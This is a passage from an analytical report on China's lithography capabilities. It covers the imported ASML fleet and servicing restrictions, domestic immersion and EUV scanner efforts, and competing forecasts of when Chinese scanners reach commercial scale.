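Domestic output is still worth counting because a government can stop imports within months. In the example, the base would grow from 270 to 490 scanners in four years with imports, but only to 310 without them. It is better to forecast both cases and say how likely a ban is than to average them, since the average would match neither case.

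Domestic scanners could also be more useful than their quality suggests if China can't import more scanners. A Chinese machine good enough for 28 nm chips could replace an NXT:1980Di in an older fab, and the owner could move the ASML machine to a 7 nm-class line. Both versions of the MATCH Act restrict equipment transfers within China, which partly closes off this option, but it is unclear whether American officials could detect such a move.

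### Parts, service and upgrades

Age alone is a weak reason to expect the imported fleet to decline. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, so a scanner bought in 2022 could easily last into the 2040s. But ASML supplied parts and engineers for most of those older machines, and a scanner needs regular calibration to keep placing patterns to within a nanometre or two.

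A loss of service would probably first reduce the hours that scanners run. If 270 scanners ran 90% of the time and this fell to 80% (both illustrative figures), the owners would lose the capacity of 30 machines, or two-thirds of a year's imports. Overlay drift would be harder to see from outside and might do more damage, since it would lower yields on the finest layers first.

The MATCH Act defines servicing broadly, to include in-person or remote repair and calibration, software updates, training and advice on maintenance practice. ASML would need a licence to install its upgrade packages at a restricted fab. The bill also restricts components, so the fab could not order the parts and fit them itself.

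SMIC still brought its N+2 and then N+3 processes into volume production after the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced fabs. But the ban did not cover ASML's non-American employees, so SMIC's progress gives little idea of what would happen if all of ASML's engineers had to stay away.

Chinese fabs have other ways to get parts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that some had upgraded older ASML immersion scanners with components from second-hand markets, such as wafer stages and lenses. AI Futures Project describes a Chinese EUV prototype built partly from pieces of older ASML machines and from suppliers' components bought second-hand, with chains of intermediary companies used to hide the buyer. If China's EUV project can get EUV parts, which ASML forbids its core suppliers to sell to anyone else, a fab can probably find a spare part for a common immersion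 scanner.

Such purchases are less likely to be enough to maintain a hundred fabs for years. Second-hand parts are limited in number and are not guaranteed to match the machine. Chinese engineers can also take scanners apart for spares or to learn how to copy the components, but a dismantled scanner can't print wafers. Without ASML's help, the fleet would therefore be more likely to shrink gradually than to stop working all at once.

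## China's own scanners and planned output

If China could no longer buy or maintain imported scanners, its own toolmakers would have to supply replacements. These companies already sell dry scanners and have begun to make immersion scanners in very small numbers. Their only known EUV machine is a prototype.

| Machine | Maker | Light | Reported capability | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB800 | SMEE | 365 nm (i-line), dry | no figures | on sale |
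| SSC800 | SMEE | 248 nm (KrF), dry | no figures | on sale |
| SSA600 | SMEE | 193 nm, dry | 90 nm class | reports disagree |
| SSA/800 | SMEE | 193 nm, immersion | 28 nm class | announced in 2023, never deployed |
| No public name | Yuliangsheng | 193 nm, immersion | 28 nm class | on trial at SMIC from 2025 |
| No public name | Aishengna | 193 nm, immersion | 28 nm class | in early production in 2026 |
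| EUV prototype | state project | 13.5 nm | generates light | under test in 2025 |

### SMEE's dry machines

SMEE showed two scanners, the SSC800 and the SSB800, at the Shanghai fair in November 2026. According to 21世纪经济报道, SMEE says their imaging equals that of comparable foreign machines and their overlay and throughput are close behind the best, but it gives no numbers for overlay or throughput. Aishengna has disclosed nothing about its own scanners.

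Neither machine could print the fine layers of an AI chip. The numerical aperture of a dry scanner cannot exceed 1, so even with perfect optics the finest pitch is 2 × 0.25 × 248 = 124 nm for 248 nm light and about 183 nm for 365 nm light. Real machines fall well short of these limits, so the SSC800 could not print the 128 nm mandrels for the fins on SMIC's N+3. It is suited to the coarser layers that every chip has.

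In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan ($16 million) to supply a KrF scanner with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay error of 15 nm, Tom's Hardware reports. That overlay error is six times the 2.5 nm that ASML specifies between two of its NXT:1980Di machines. A contract sets minimum performance, so the SSC800 may do better.

SMEE also says its machines run more than 92% of the time. Its claim of ten million wafers is less impressive than it sounds. If SMEE counts every pass through a scanner, a single one of ASML's fastest immersion machines would reach that total in less than five years at 6,000 passes a day.

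SMEE has a poor record with finer machines. One Tom's Hardware article reports that the SSA600 was in mass production by May 2025, but another, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, reports that SMEE built the prototype in 2011 and never achieved sustained sales. A 2023 claim that SMEE had developed a 28 nm immersion scanner was soon withdrawn. This history is a good reason to wait for evidence from a fab before believing an announcement.

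### The immersion scanner on trial at SMIC

The Financial Times reported in September 2025, citing two anonymous sources, that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's scanner (Ma, 2025, *SMIC trials homegrown lithography kit*). According to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025), the same report said that early results were promising and that Yuliangsheng was trying to replace the remaining imported parts. But new DUV machines usually need at least a year of repeated adjustment before they are stable enough for production.

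van Gerven (2025), in *SMIC tests domestically developed immersion tool*, expected the step from prototype to high-yield mass production to take years even if the tests went well. SMIC itself aimed to start using the machine on production lines from 2027.

Yuliangsheng may have had three machines in fabs by the end of 2025, though neither the company nor any customer has confirmed this. A successful scanner would make China less dependent on ASML but would not allow finer chips, because, as heise online's *7 nanometers* points out, SMIC's imported machines can already print everything this one can.

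Some articles call this scanner "Mount Everest", but TrendForce and van Gerven both use that name for a separate EUV project at SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's shareholder. Anyone who confuses the two could mistake a trial of an immersion scanner for one of an EUV machine.

### Five machines in 2026, twenty in 2027

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported the Chinese production on 27 July 2026, citing two people familiar with the situation. It did not name the manufacturer, a state-backed company in Shanghai. The company planned to make about five immersion scanners in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to the summary in Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough*. The first customers would be SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT, all of which the original MATCH Act names as targets.

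Reuters identified the company as Aishengna a day later. *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), The Straits Times' version of the Reuters story, credits both the output plan and the customer list to The Information. Reuters' own source therefore supports the claim that production has begun, but the figures of 5 and 20 still come from The Information's two sources. Later articles repeat the figures without adding a source.

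It is unclear whether Aishengna has delivered any machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the company had delivered its first five, but a day or two earlier Reuters had described delivery as still to come. The reports may differ because the five include test machines from 2025, in which case they would not show that Aishengna had met its 2026 target. As of early December, no customer appears to have announced a delivery or a qualification result.

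| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese immersion scanners, planned | about 5 | about 20 |
| ASML immersion scanners, capacity | about 130 | about 170 |
| **China as a share of ASML** | **3.8%** | **11.8%** |
| Chinese EUV scanners | 0 | 0 |
| ASML low-NA EUV scanners, capacity | about 65 | about 85 |
| **China as a share of ASML** | **0%** | **0%** |

ASML plans to increase its annual output of immersion scanners by 40, and Aishengna plans to increase its own by 15. China's output would triple as a share of ASML's, but the gap would grow from 125 to 150 machines a year.

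The 2027 ratio depends mostly on whether Aishengna meets its target. If it makes ten machines, the ratio is 5.9%. ASML's figure is less likely to change much, because the company is looking to expand further "especially in 2028 and beyond", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026).

A count of machines also gives a Chinese scanner the same weight as a new ASML one. Press reports compare the Chinese machine with ASML's NXT:1950i, a 2008 model. If it matches that model, it would make about 4,000 exposures a day, compared with 6,000 for ASML's latest. Twenty Chinese machines would then add as much capacity as 13 new ASML machines, and the 2027 ratio would fall to about 8%.

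Converting EUV scanners to an equivalent number of immersion scanners shows roughly how much the missing EUV machines matter, which a ratio of zero does not. On layers where one EUV exposure replaces four immersion exposures, an EUV scanner does the work of about three immersion scanners. At that rate, ASML's 85 EUV machines in 2027 would be equivalent to another 255 immersion machines, and Aishengna's 20 machines would be less than 5% of the combined total.

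The plan looks more significant when compared with China's imports. Twenty machines would be 44% of the estimated 45 immersion scanners that China has been importing each year. They would also exceed recent sales by Nikon, the only other established maker, which sold 11 immersion scanners in its 2024 financial year and none in the first three quarters of the next. A toolmaker can therefore rank second in the world in this market with very few sales.

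### "Mass production" of five machines

Aishengna plans to make one scanner every ten weeks in 2026, while ASML finishes an immersion scanner about every three days. The Information and Reuters both described Aishengna's plan as mass production, but HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* describes a project moving from prototypes into early production, which fits these rates better.

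The phrase may still indicate progress. A company that builds five machines to one design has gone further than a laboratory that builds a single prototype by hand, because it has to order parts in batches and teach its staff to assemble each machine the same way. But Reuters' source expected Aishengna's scanner to need further testing, so the design may still change after the first machines leave the factory.

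A delivered scanner adds no capacity until the fab qualifies it. The fab installs the machine, prints test wafers, measures the patterns and compares the yield with that of its existing scanners. If a fault appears, the toolmaker fixes it and the tests start again. If five machines were delivered in late 2026 and each took a year to qualify, they would add nothing to China's chip output until late 2027.

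Five machines shared among three customers also means one or two for each. A fab with only one scanner of a given type cannot check how well two of them match, and has to send wafers back to its ASML machines whenever the new one stops. JPMorgan analysts wrote that "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs" are what matter in volume manufacturing. Nobody outside the project has any of those figures for Aishengna's machine.

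Chinese fabs have reasons to buy Chinese scanners even if they are poor, so sales will not show how good the scanners are. Since the end of 2025, fabs have had to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware. They may also want an alternative in case of a ban. Sterling explains in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that a weaker scanner normally means lower productivity and a higher cost per chip, but that Chinese firms may prefer this to relying on machines whose servicing Washington could stop.

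CXMT also has a commercial reason. It has no EUV, so it makes its finest memory chips by multipatterning with immersion scanners. Memory prices rose steeply in 2026, so even a slow and somewhat inaccurate scanner could pay for itself. HotHardware expects the first machines to be more useful for memory and supporting chips than for processors. If so, some of the 20 scanners planned for 2027 would not directly increase SMIC's output of AI processors.

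### 28 nm in one exposure, 7 nm in several

Reports usually describe the Chinese immersion scanner as able to print 28 nm-class chips in a single exposure and 7 nm-class chips by multipatterning. The finest wires on a typical 28 nm process repeat about every 90 nm, which is above the 76 to 80 nm limit for one immersion exposure. Any immersion scanner with an NA of 1.35 that works as designed can print them, so the 28 nm claim describes the machine's resolution and little else.

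The second half is true of almost any such scanner. It also leaves out how accurately the machine places cuts and vias, which the yield depends on.

Two scanners could both truthfully be called "7 nm-capable" yet produce very different yields, because small differences in accuracy add up over many masks. Tom's Hardware cites a comparison in which a 7 nm process without EUV needs about 19 multipatterning masks up to the second metal layer, against about 10 for a similar process with EUV. To use invented loss rates, if alignment errors ruin 0.5% of the dies at each of those 19 masks, 91% survive. If a less accurate scanner ruins 3% at each mask, 56% survive.

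SMIC already has yield problems with ASML's scanners. SemiAnalysis has put the defect density of SMIC's 7 nm process at about twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6. A domestic scanner would have to be very good to avoid raising it further, at least on the finest layers. The Financial Times' sources thought the machine could make 5 nm chips too, but with lower yields.

A fab could, however, use the Chinese scanner only for undemanding layers, such as metals 7 to 10 on N+3, and free time on its ASML scanners for the difficult ones. The Chinese scanner could then add to 7 nm output even if it were not accurate enough to make a 7 nm chip by itself.

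### Parts and materials

Most components of the new immersion scanners are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan. Delays at local suppliers have held back output in 2026. One Tom's Hardware article conflates these facts and attributes the delays to the Japanese parts. The distinction matters because Chinese suppliers can eventually fix their delays, but Japan could suddenly cut off its parts.

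Nobody has said which parts are Japanese, but the laser is a plausible guess. Cymer, Gigaphoton and Coherent supply more than 80% of the lasers for 193 nm scanners. ASML owns Cymer, and Gigaphoton is Japanese. China's own laser maker, Beijing RSLaser, has a 193 nm prototype, but it is intended for 90 nm and 65 nm-class scanners, several generations behind what a 28 nm immersion machine requires.

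Precision optics are the other obvious weakness. Zeiss has been ASML's only supplier of projection optics since 1983, and a newcomer has to match decades of experience in shaping and measuring lenses.

The percentage of domestic parts is a poor measure of such gaps. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) repeats SMEE's figure for its front-end machines, which print circuits on wafers. The remaining tenth could include a part the machine cannot run without. SMEE's list of systems under full domestic control includes the lens, the stages and the alignment sensors, but not the laser. SMEE makes dry scanners, so its figure cannot be applied to Aishengna's immersion machine.

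A scanner needs a coater track beside it to spread photoresist on the wafer, bake it and develop the pattern after exposure. Tokyo Electron of Japan had 89% of the world market for coater tracks in 2022. The Chinese firm Kingsemi has reached 28 nm-class capability and is working towards 14 nm, so tracks look like less of a problem than lasers.

Photoresist may be a bigger obstacle. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5% of the market for resists that work with 193 nm light. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the immersion type, according to Tom's Hardware. The article gives no source for that figure, but one supplier's history makes it believable. Nata Opto-electronic built a production line for 25 tonnes a year and later expanded it to 50. A customer qualified its resist in December 2020, but by 2024 the company was still selling very little. The chairman of another supplier,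 Xuzhou B&C, expects mass production of China's core advanced resists to take five more years.

Chipmakers are slow to switch resists because a new one can change the width of every line on a layer, and they then have to requalify the process. Fabs use resist continuously and it spoils in storage, so they cannot stockpile a ten-year supply as they might stockpile scanners.

The shortage of Chinese-made resist affects imported scanners as much as domestic ones, so China's ASML machines would also run out of resist if Japan stopped selling it. Aishengna's scanner could reduce China's dependence on the Netherlands while leaving its dependence on Japan almost unchanged.

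### The EUV prototype

China's EUV machine is in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Two people with knowledge of the project told Reuters that former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering the company's machines. The team finished it in early 2025, and it generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip when Reuters published *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). The same two people said the government wants working chips from it by 2028, but they thought 2030 was more realistic.

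Tom's Hardware says the prototype has not yet exposed a wafer, but Reuters did not report this. Engineers can print test lines on a wafer long before they can make a chip, so the prototype may be further along than Tom's Hardware suggests.

ASML's EUV machines are about the size of a school bus. After failing to match that size, the Chinese team made its prototype many times larger to get more power, and it now fills nearly a whole factory floor. Size alone doesn't matter much in a prototype, but it suggests that the builders are still struggling to produce and deliver enough light.

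In ASML's design, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light. Lenses would absorb this light, so mirrors guide it to the mask and then to the wafer. Even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten such mirrors (the actual number varies by design), 2.8% is left. If each mirror reflected 60%, only 0.6% would be left, about a fifth as much. Slightly worse mirrors can therefore make a scanner several times slower, and errors in their shape also blur the pattern.

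Reuters' sources thought the prototype was furthest behind in optics. A state institute in Changchun made the prototype operational by feeding the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still needed significant refinement.

The project relies heavily on foreign parts. It uses components salvaged from ASML machines or bought second-hand and, according to two sources, export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon told Reuters it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines.

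Salvaged parts are too scarce to supply a production line. To build even five EUV machines a year, China would probably need its own manufacturers for most of the parts it now salvages.

Two Chinese research groups have reported results on EUV light sources, though it is unclear whether the Shenzhen machine uses either design. Lin Nan, who used to lead ASML's work on light sources, has a laser-driven source that turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light. Tom's Hardware puts the commercial requirement at about 5.5%. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses a laser-assisted electrical discharge and has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 watts for ASML's production sources. With the same optics and resist, a 100-watt source would take six times as long to expose each part of the wafer.

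Hutcheson (2025) of TechInsights argued in *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* that China had a light source, not a lithography tool. He was responding to spring 2025 reports of a discharge source, which he called "little more than a lightbulb". He judged it to be a version of Western technology from 15 years earlier, and 20 times less powerful. The only EUV scanner ever delivered with that kind of source went to imec, a Belgian research centre, in 2011. ASML chose the more complicated laser-driven design because it produces much more energy.

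Hutcheson wrote seven months before Reuters revealed the Shenzhen prototype, which is more than a lightbulb because its source is connected to working optics. His distinction still applies, though, because a chipmaker needs a machine that can place a pattern accurately on wafer after wafer, and there is no public evidence that the prototype can do this even once.

Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that China would have made "meaningful progress" if the light source was reliable, had enough power and did not cause too much contamination. He had no doubt that a Chinese EUV machine was technically feasible. Reuters' sources confirmed that the prototype produces light, but Reuters gives no figures for its power, reliability or contamination.

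## Forecasts of when Chinese scanners reach commercial scale

In June 2026, AI Futures Project forecast that Chinese immersion scanners would reach commercial scale in the mid-2030s and Chinese EUV scanners in the late 2030s. The group matched each Chinese machine to an earlier ASML machine and added the years ASML then took to reach commercial scale. Few other public forecasts include their calculations, so this one is easier to check and correct than most.

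### What counts as commercial scale

The forecast's two milestones are large-scale commercial use of Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips and of Chinese EUV scanners that can make chips at 5 nm or beyond. A machine that only produces light, or a few working chips in a laboratory, meets neither milestone.

Requiring volume use rather than a first working machine can add more than a decade to a forecast. ASML had EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. Two forecasters who agree on the facts could therefore give dates 13 years apart if they forecast different milestones.

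AI Futures Project does not say how many scanners or wafers would make commercial use "large-scale", so people could disagree about borderline cases.

### Adding ASML's years

The group uses two methods. The industry method starts from the year China began work on a technology and adds the time the world's industry needed to get from its first work to commercial production. The product method finds the machine in ASML's history closest to China's best current machine, and adds the years from that ASML machine to commercial production.

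| Forecast | Years needed outside China | Counted in China from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry method | 30 (first DUV research tool, 1988, to TSMC's 7 nm, 2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | **2032** |
| | 27 (ASML's first KrF scanner, 1991, to 2018) | SMEE's first KrF scanner, 2011 | **2038** |
| Immersion, product method | 8 (ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di, 2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | **2033** |
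| | 11 (2007 to TSMC's 7 nm, 2018) | the same prototype | **2036** |
| EUV, industry method | 23 (EUV LLC, a research consortium, 1997, to TSMC's 5 nm, 2020) | "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | **2038** |
| | 23 (the same) | Huawei's push into chip tools, 2021 | **2044** |
| EUV, product method | 12 (ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 to 2020) | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | **2037** |
| | 14 (demonstration machines of 2006 to 2020) | the same prototype | **2039** |

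The group uses the midpoint of each range as its median, which gives 2035 and 2034.5 for immersion and 2041 and 2038 for EUV. The ranges come from choosing different start and end dates, not from estimating probabilities, so 2033 to 2036 has no stated probability, such as 90%, of containing the true date.

The product method assumes that China's toolmaking lag stays constant. Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype resembles ASML's 2007 machines, so the gap in immersion tools is 18 years. Adding 18 years to 2015 and 2018 gives 2033 and 2036. The gap in EUV tools is 17 to 19 years, and adding that to 2020 gives 2037 to 2039. Each year China cuts from the gap makes the forecast one year earlier.

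The earlier immersion date, 2033, does not strictly fit the group's own definition. It counts to 2015, when ASML began selling a scanner capable of 7 nm, but the milestone requires commercial use, which began in 2018. Under the strict definition, the product method gives only 2036. However, TSMC presumably spent part of those three years developing the 7 nm process, whereas SMIC has been running 7 nm-class processes on ASML scanners since 2022. A good Chinese scanner could join a working production line, so the gap between machine and production could be shorter than TSMC's, though no Chinese fab has the same head start with EUV.

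### One company's history

The forecast relies on ASML because there are almost no other cases to study. Nikon sells a few immersion scanners, and only ASML has sold commercial EUV machines. One company's history is enough to estimate how long development takes, but not how much that time would vary between attempts. Both methods also use ASML's and TSMC's dates, so their agreement on about 2035 for immersion is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

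The forecast may be too optimistic about China because it is based on ASML, which succeeded in commercializing EUV where Canon and Nikon failed. An average over every company that tried would include a good chance of never succeeding.

When Canon and Nikon gave up on EUV, chipmakers could still buy scanners from ASML. Chinese fabs cannot buy EUV scanners from anyone, and the Chinese government treats replacing foreign scanners as a national mission. China is therefore less likely to abandon EUV than to take much longer to develop it than ASML did, though how much longer cannot be estimated from a single case.

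### Matching the machines

Which ASML machine is equivalent to a Chinese one depends on the specification compared. Zafar's *China Might Be 15 Years Behind US, ASML In Chipmaking* compares ASML's machines with a dry 193 nm scanner that a Chinese government document lists with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay of 8 nm. ASML had offered that resolution since at least 2009. Its closest current product, the XT:1460K, has about the same resolution but an overlay below 2.5 nm. The Chinese machine could therefore be matched by resolution alone to one that ASML still sells, but its overlay would put it many years behind.

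The 28 nm rating of Yuliangsheng's scanner describes its resolution, and nobody outside the project knows its overlay. AI Futures Project expected Yuliangsheng to have a machine like ASML's NXT:1950i in 2027, so it chose 2007, two years before ASML shipped that machine. If the Chinese scanner's overlay is worse than its resolution suggests, the forecast dates are too early.

For EUV, the group matched the Chinese machine to ASML's 2006 demonstration machines rather than its first full prototype, the NXE:3100 of 2010, because the Chinese machine depends heavily on foreign parts. Matching it to the NXE:3100 would have given a forecast of 2035. Matching it to a point before 2006 is also defensible, since ASML's demonstration machines went to outside users, while the Chinese machine was still being tested in its builders' laboratory. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*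 (Jo, 2026) reports that China was advertising an EUV breakthrough in October. Such claims should change the match only if they come with printed wafers or figures for the light source's power.

The industry method depends on when each effort began. ASML grew out of Philips and inherited its research from the 1980s, while SMEE started almost from scratch, so counting from 2002 probably gives too early a forecast. SMEE's first state programme also fell well short of its goal, a dry 193 nm scanner, and the government had to launch a second in 2008. Starting the 30-year count in 2008 moves the forecast from 2032 to 2038.

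### Whether China will keep ASML's pace

To reach the immersion milestone by 2030, China would have to progress from its 2025 prototypes 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast as ASML did. For EUV, it would have to progress 2.4 to 2.8 times as fast.

The group's dates allow a rough comparison of China's pace with the global industry's. The global industry took 19 years to get from its first DUV research tool to ASML's 2007 machines, while China took 23 years to get from SMEE's founding to a comparable prototype. Measured from each one's first KrF scanner, the global industry took 16 years and China took 14. China has developed immersion lithography about as fast as the industry that pioneered it, although China knew from 2004 that the technology could work.

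The same test is less clear for EUV. The world took 9 to 11 years to get from the 1997 consortium to demonstration machines. China took ten years to reach a prototype if its effort began in 2015, but only four if it began in 2021. Four years would mean China moved more than twice as fast as ASML had, and would make the 2044 forecast look much too late. But the prototype contains salvaged ASML parts, which may have saved time that China will later need to make its own.

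**Known solutions.** China can skip some of ASML's dead ends. ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin droplets, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. Knowing the right design still leaves most of the engineering to do. TrendForce (2025) estimates that the light source, the optics, the mask and the exposure environment each took around ten years of research and gradual improvement to be nearly ready for volume production. Separate teams can work on all four at once, but the slowest part determines when the scanner is finished.

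**Hired engineers.** The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, surveyed seven semiconductor experts in 2021. They rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and access to machines combined. People in the Shenzhen project said their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. ASML can do little to stop such hiring, because privacy laws limit how it tracks people who leave and its contracts are hard to enforce in China. But much of the know-how is outside ASML. An engineer who assembled scanners at ASML's headquarters in Veldhoven does not necessarily know how Zeiss makes the mirrors.

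Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times, and a former employee took trade secrets to China, though ASML thought the loss was probably not material to its business. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the US Department of Commerce told ASML it suspected that one of its EUV machines had reached China. A complete machine would be far more useful than loose parts because engineers could measure how the parts fit together, but they would still have to work out how to manufacture each one.

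The third phase of China's main semiconductor fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets. ASML's suppliers had to justify their EUV research commercially without knowing whether the machines would sell. Chinese suppliers face less of that risk. Their customers could also want more than 100 EUV scanners a year, while ASML's early customers wanted tens. State money can pay for several competing designs at once and for factories built before there are orders. It does less to shorten a year of tests in a fab, and spreading it over too many projects could leave each without enough staff or test time to finish.

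ASML's suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf were world leaders in optics and lasers before work on EUV began. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of universities and state laboratories and have never made such parts commercially. Their inexperience is probably the strongest reason to expect China to take longer than ASML did, because one bad component can hold up the whole machine.

Chinese toolmakers have had nothing like the help ASML got from its customers. A TSMC director described ASML and TSMC as "one team" in developing EUV. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that academics, not industrial engineers, had checked the country's scanners, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on in its fab. In 2025 a source told Nikkei Asia that most Chinese production lines still used ASML or Nikon machines, even if they were older models. Chinese fabs also have less experience,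 so they may find it harder to tell whether the scanner or another machine caused a defect.

SMIC's trial of the Yuliangsheng scanner suggests that this last obstacle is shrinking, at least for immersion. Export controls have given fabs a reason to help that they lacked when SMEE was trying to sell its dry scanners. China could therefore plausibly move somewhat faster than ASML did on immersion. Suppliers matter more for EUV, and there is little reason yet to expect China to sustain twice ASML's pace without foreign parts.

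(China might also avoid copying ASML's light source at all. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to produce EUV light with a particle accelerator and have reportedly received funding for a test site. If that worked, ASML's history would be a poor guide, but the project is at an early stage and would supply only the light.)

### Faster AI

ASML developed its machines without modern AI, so using its pace as a baseline assumes that AI will not speed up the work much. AI Futures Project calls this a large source of uncertainty. It expects coding agents to help with the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine, and more powerful AI to improve simulations and run automated laboratories. It does not adjust its dates for any of this.

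Five months later, the same group forecast much faster AI progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. AI Futures Project wrote the June update with another publication, The Substrate, so the two forecasts may come from different people, but they are hard to reconcile. On the June dates, most of the work on Chinese scanners would happen after such AI existed.

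Suppose China keeps ASML's pace until the start of 2028, and AI then does half of the remaining work ten times faster. The other half, such as polishing mirrors and testing machines in fabs, takes as long as before. Each remaining year of work would then take 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 years. If ASML's pace implies a 2037 date for EUV, the nine years of work left at the start of 2028 would take about five.

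| Product method | No help from AI | Physical work is 50% | Physical work is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm immersion | 2033–2036 | 2031–2032 | 2032–2035 |
| 5 nm EUV | 2037–2039 | 2033–2034 | 2035–2037 |

The shares of physical work are invented, and nobody has good figures for the real ones. Even so, the calculation shows that if half the work is physical, AI can at most double the pace, however clever it is, unless it also reduces the number of experiments needed or speeds them up. Robots might eventually do that.

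China would also need access to the AI. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the trained system itself. China would still need enough computing power to run many copies of the AI, and a shortage of computing power is one of the problems Chinese scanners are supposed to solve.

The June dates are therefore best read as assuming that AI remains a modest aid to engineers. If the November forecast is even roughly right, the EUV dates are more likely than the immersion dates to be too late, because more of the EUV work remains.

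### What other forecasters expect

The most prominent rival forecast came from the bank UBS in September 2026. According to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, its analysts expect China to start manufacturing immersion machines in high volume in two to five years (2028 to 2031), but to have no viable EUV machine within a decade. They studied patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004.

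UBS thus puts China further behind than AI Futures Project does but expects immersion scanners sooner, probably because it has an easier milestone in mind. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* takes UBS's forecast to mean that Chinese companies will build immersion scanners in quantity and that chipmakers will begin to use them. That milestone doesn't require 7 nm chips. ASML shipped its first immersion scanner in 2004 and the NXT:1950i five years later. At ASML's pace, China would have a machine of that class by 2031, so both forecasts could easily be right.

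They also agree on EUV. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) notes that ASML began mass-producing EUV machines about 15 years after 2004. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, which is inside the range from the industry method. In The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026), Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, likewise said that China could demonstrate a single EUV system but was unlikely to develop one for high-volume manufacturing within ten years. The TNW and Star headlines both say "this decade", which understates the ten-year claim by about six years.

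Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis sounds much more optimistic. In a March 2026 podcast interview, he said that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV scanners by 2030. He also expected China to have working EUV machines by then, but not to be able to make many of them. Asked how many DUV machines China could build in 2030, he suggested about 100, which he called "a shot in the dark".

Patel's EUV forecast is closer to the June one than it first appears. He said ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to get it into mass production. Adding those years to 2030 gives 2035 to 2037, at most a few years ahead of the product method. His DUV forecast is harder to compare because "DUV" includes dry scanners, which SMEE has already built, and he did not mention 7 nm. But he meant machines with no Japanese lenses or stages, which the June milestone does not clearly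 require.

Estimates of how far China is "behind" must be converted into dates before they can serve as forecasts. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Dutch newspaper NRC in December 2024 that China would lag by 10 to 15 years. According to TrendForce's summary of the interview, he was describing the effect of the EUV export ban on China's semiconductor industry, not predicting when China would build its own EUV scanner. If his figure did describe the tool gap, adding it to 2020 would put commercial EUV at 2030 to 2035. Adding it to 2024, the year he spoke, would wrongly give 2034 to 2039, because the lag is measured from when ASML reached the same stage, not from the present.

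Reports differ on whether Frank Rohmund, who runs Zeiss's semiconductor business, was estimating China's current lag or the time it still needs. German coverage in September 2026 said he put China about 15 years behind, which by the same conversion means commercial EUV in 2035. *자이스 "中 EUV, ASML 따라잡는 데 15년…수출규제는 역효과* (권, 2026) reports that he called 15 years a reasonable estimate of the time China would need to develop EUV scanners, which means 2041. He also said that China's progress was hard to judge, so neither date deserves much weight.

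A group of Chinese academics and executives, including some from the toolmaker Naura and the memory maker YMTC, published proposals in the Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review*, apparently for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. They called for secure domestic production at 28 nm, stable production at 14 nm, and trial operation of a 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment. A trial line in 2030 would be consistent with large-scale 7 nm production in the early 2030s, the early end of the June range. The group has reason to ask for an ambitious national effort, so the lack of a call for volume production at 7 nm by 2030 suggests that they considered it unrealistic.

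### How wording moves the answer

Forecasting sites have asked about Chinese lithography in ways that can produce very different answers. In September 2025 Metaculus, where members of the public pool their predictions, listed three such questions:

- Its forecasters gave an 80% chance that someone would use a Chinese-made immersion scanner in volume production before 2028.
- They gave a 90% chance that a Chinese fab would have a volume process using EUV before 2033.
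- Their median date for China to manufacture EUV equipment domestically was June 2027.

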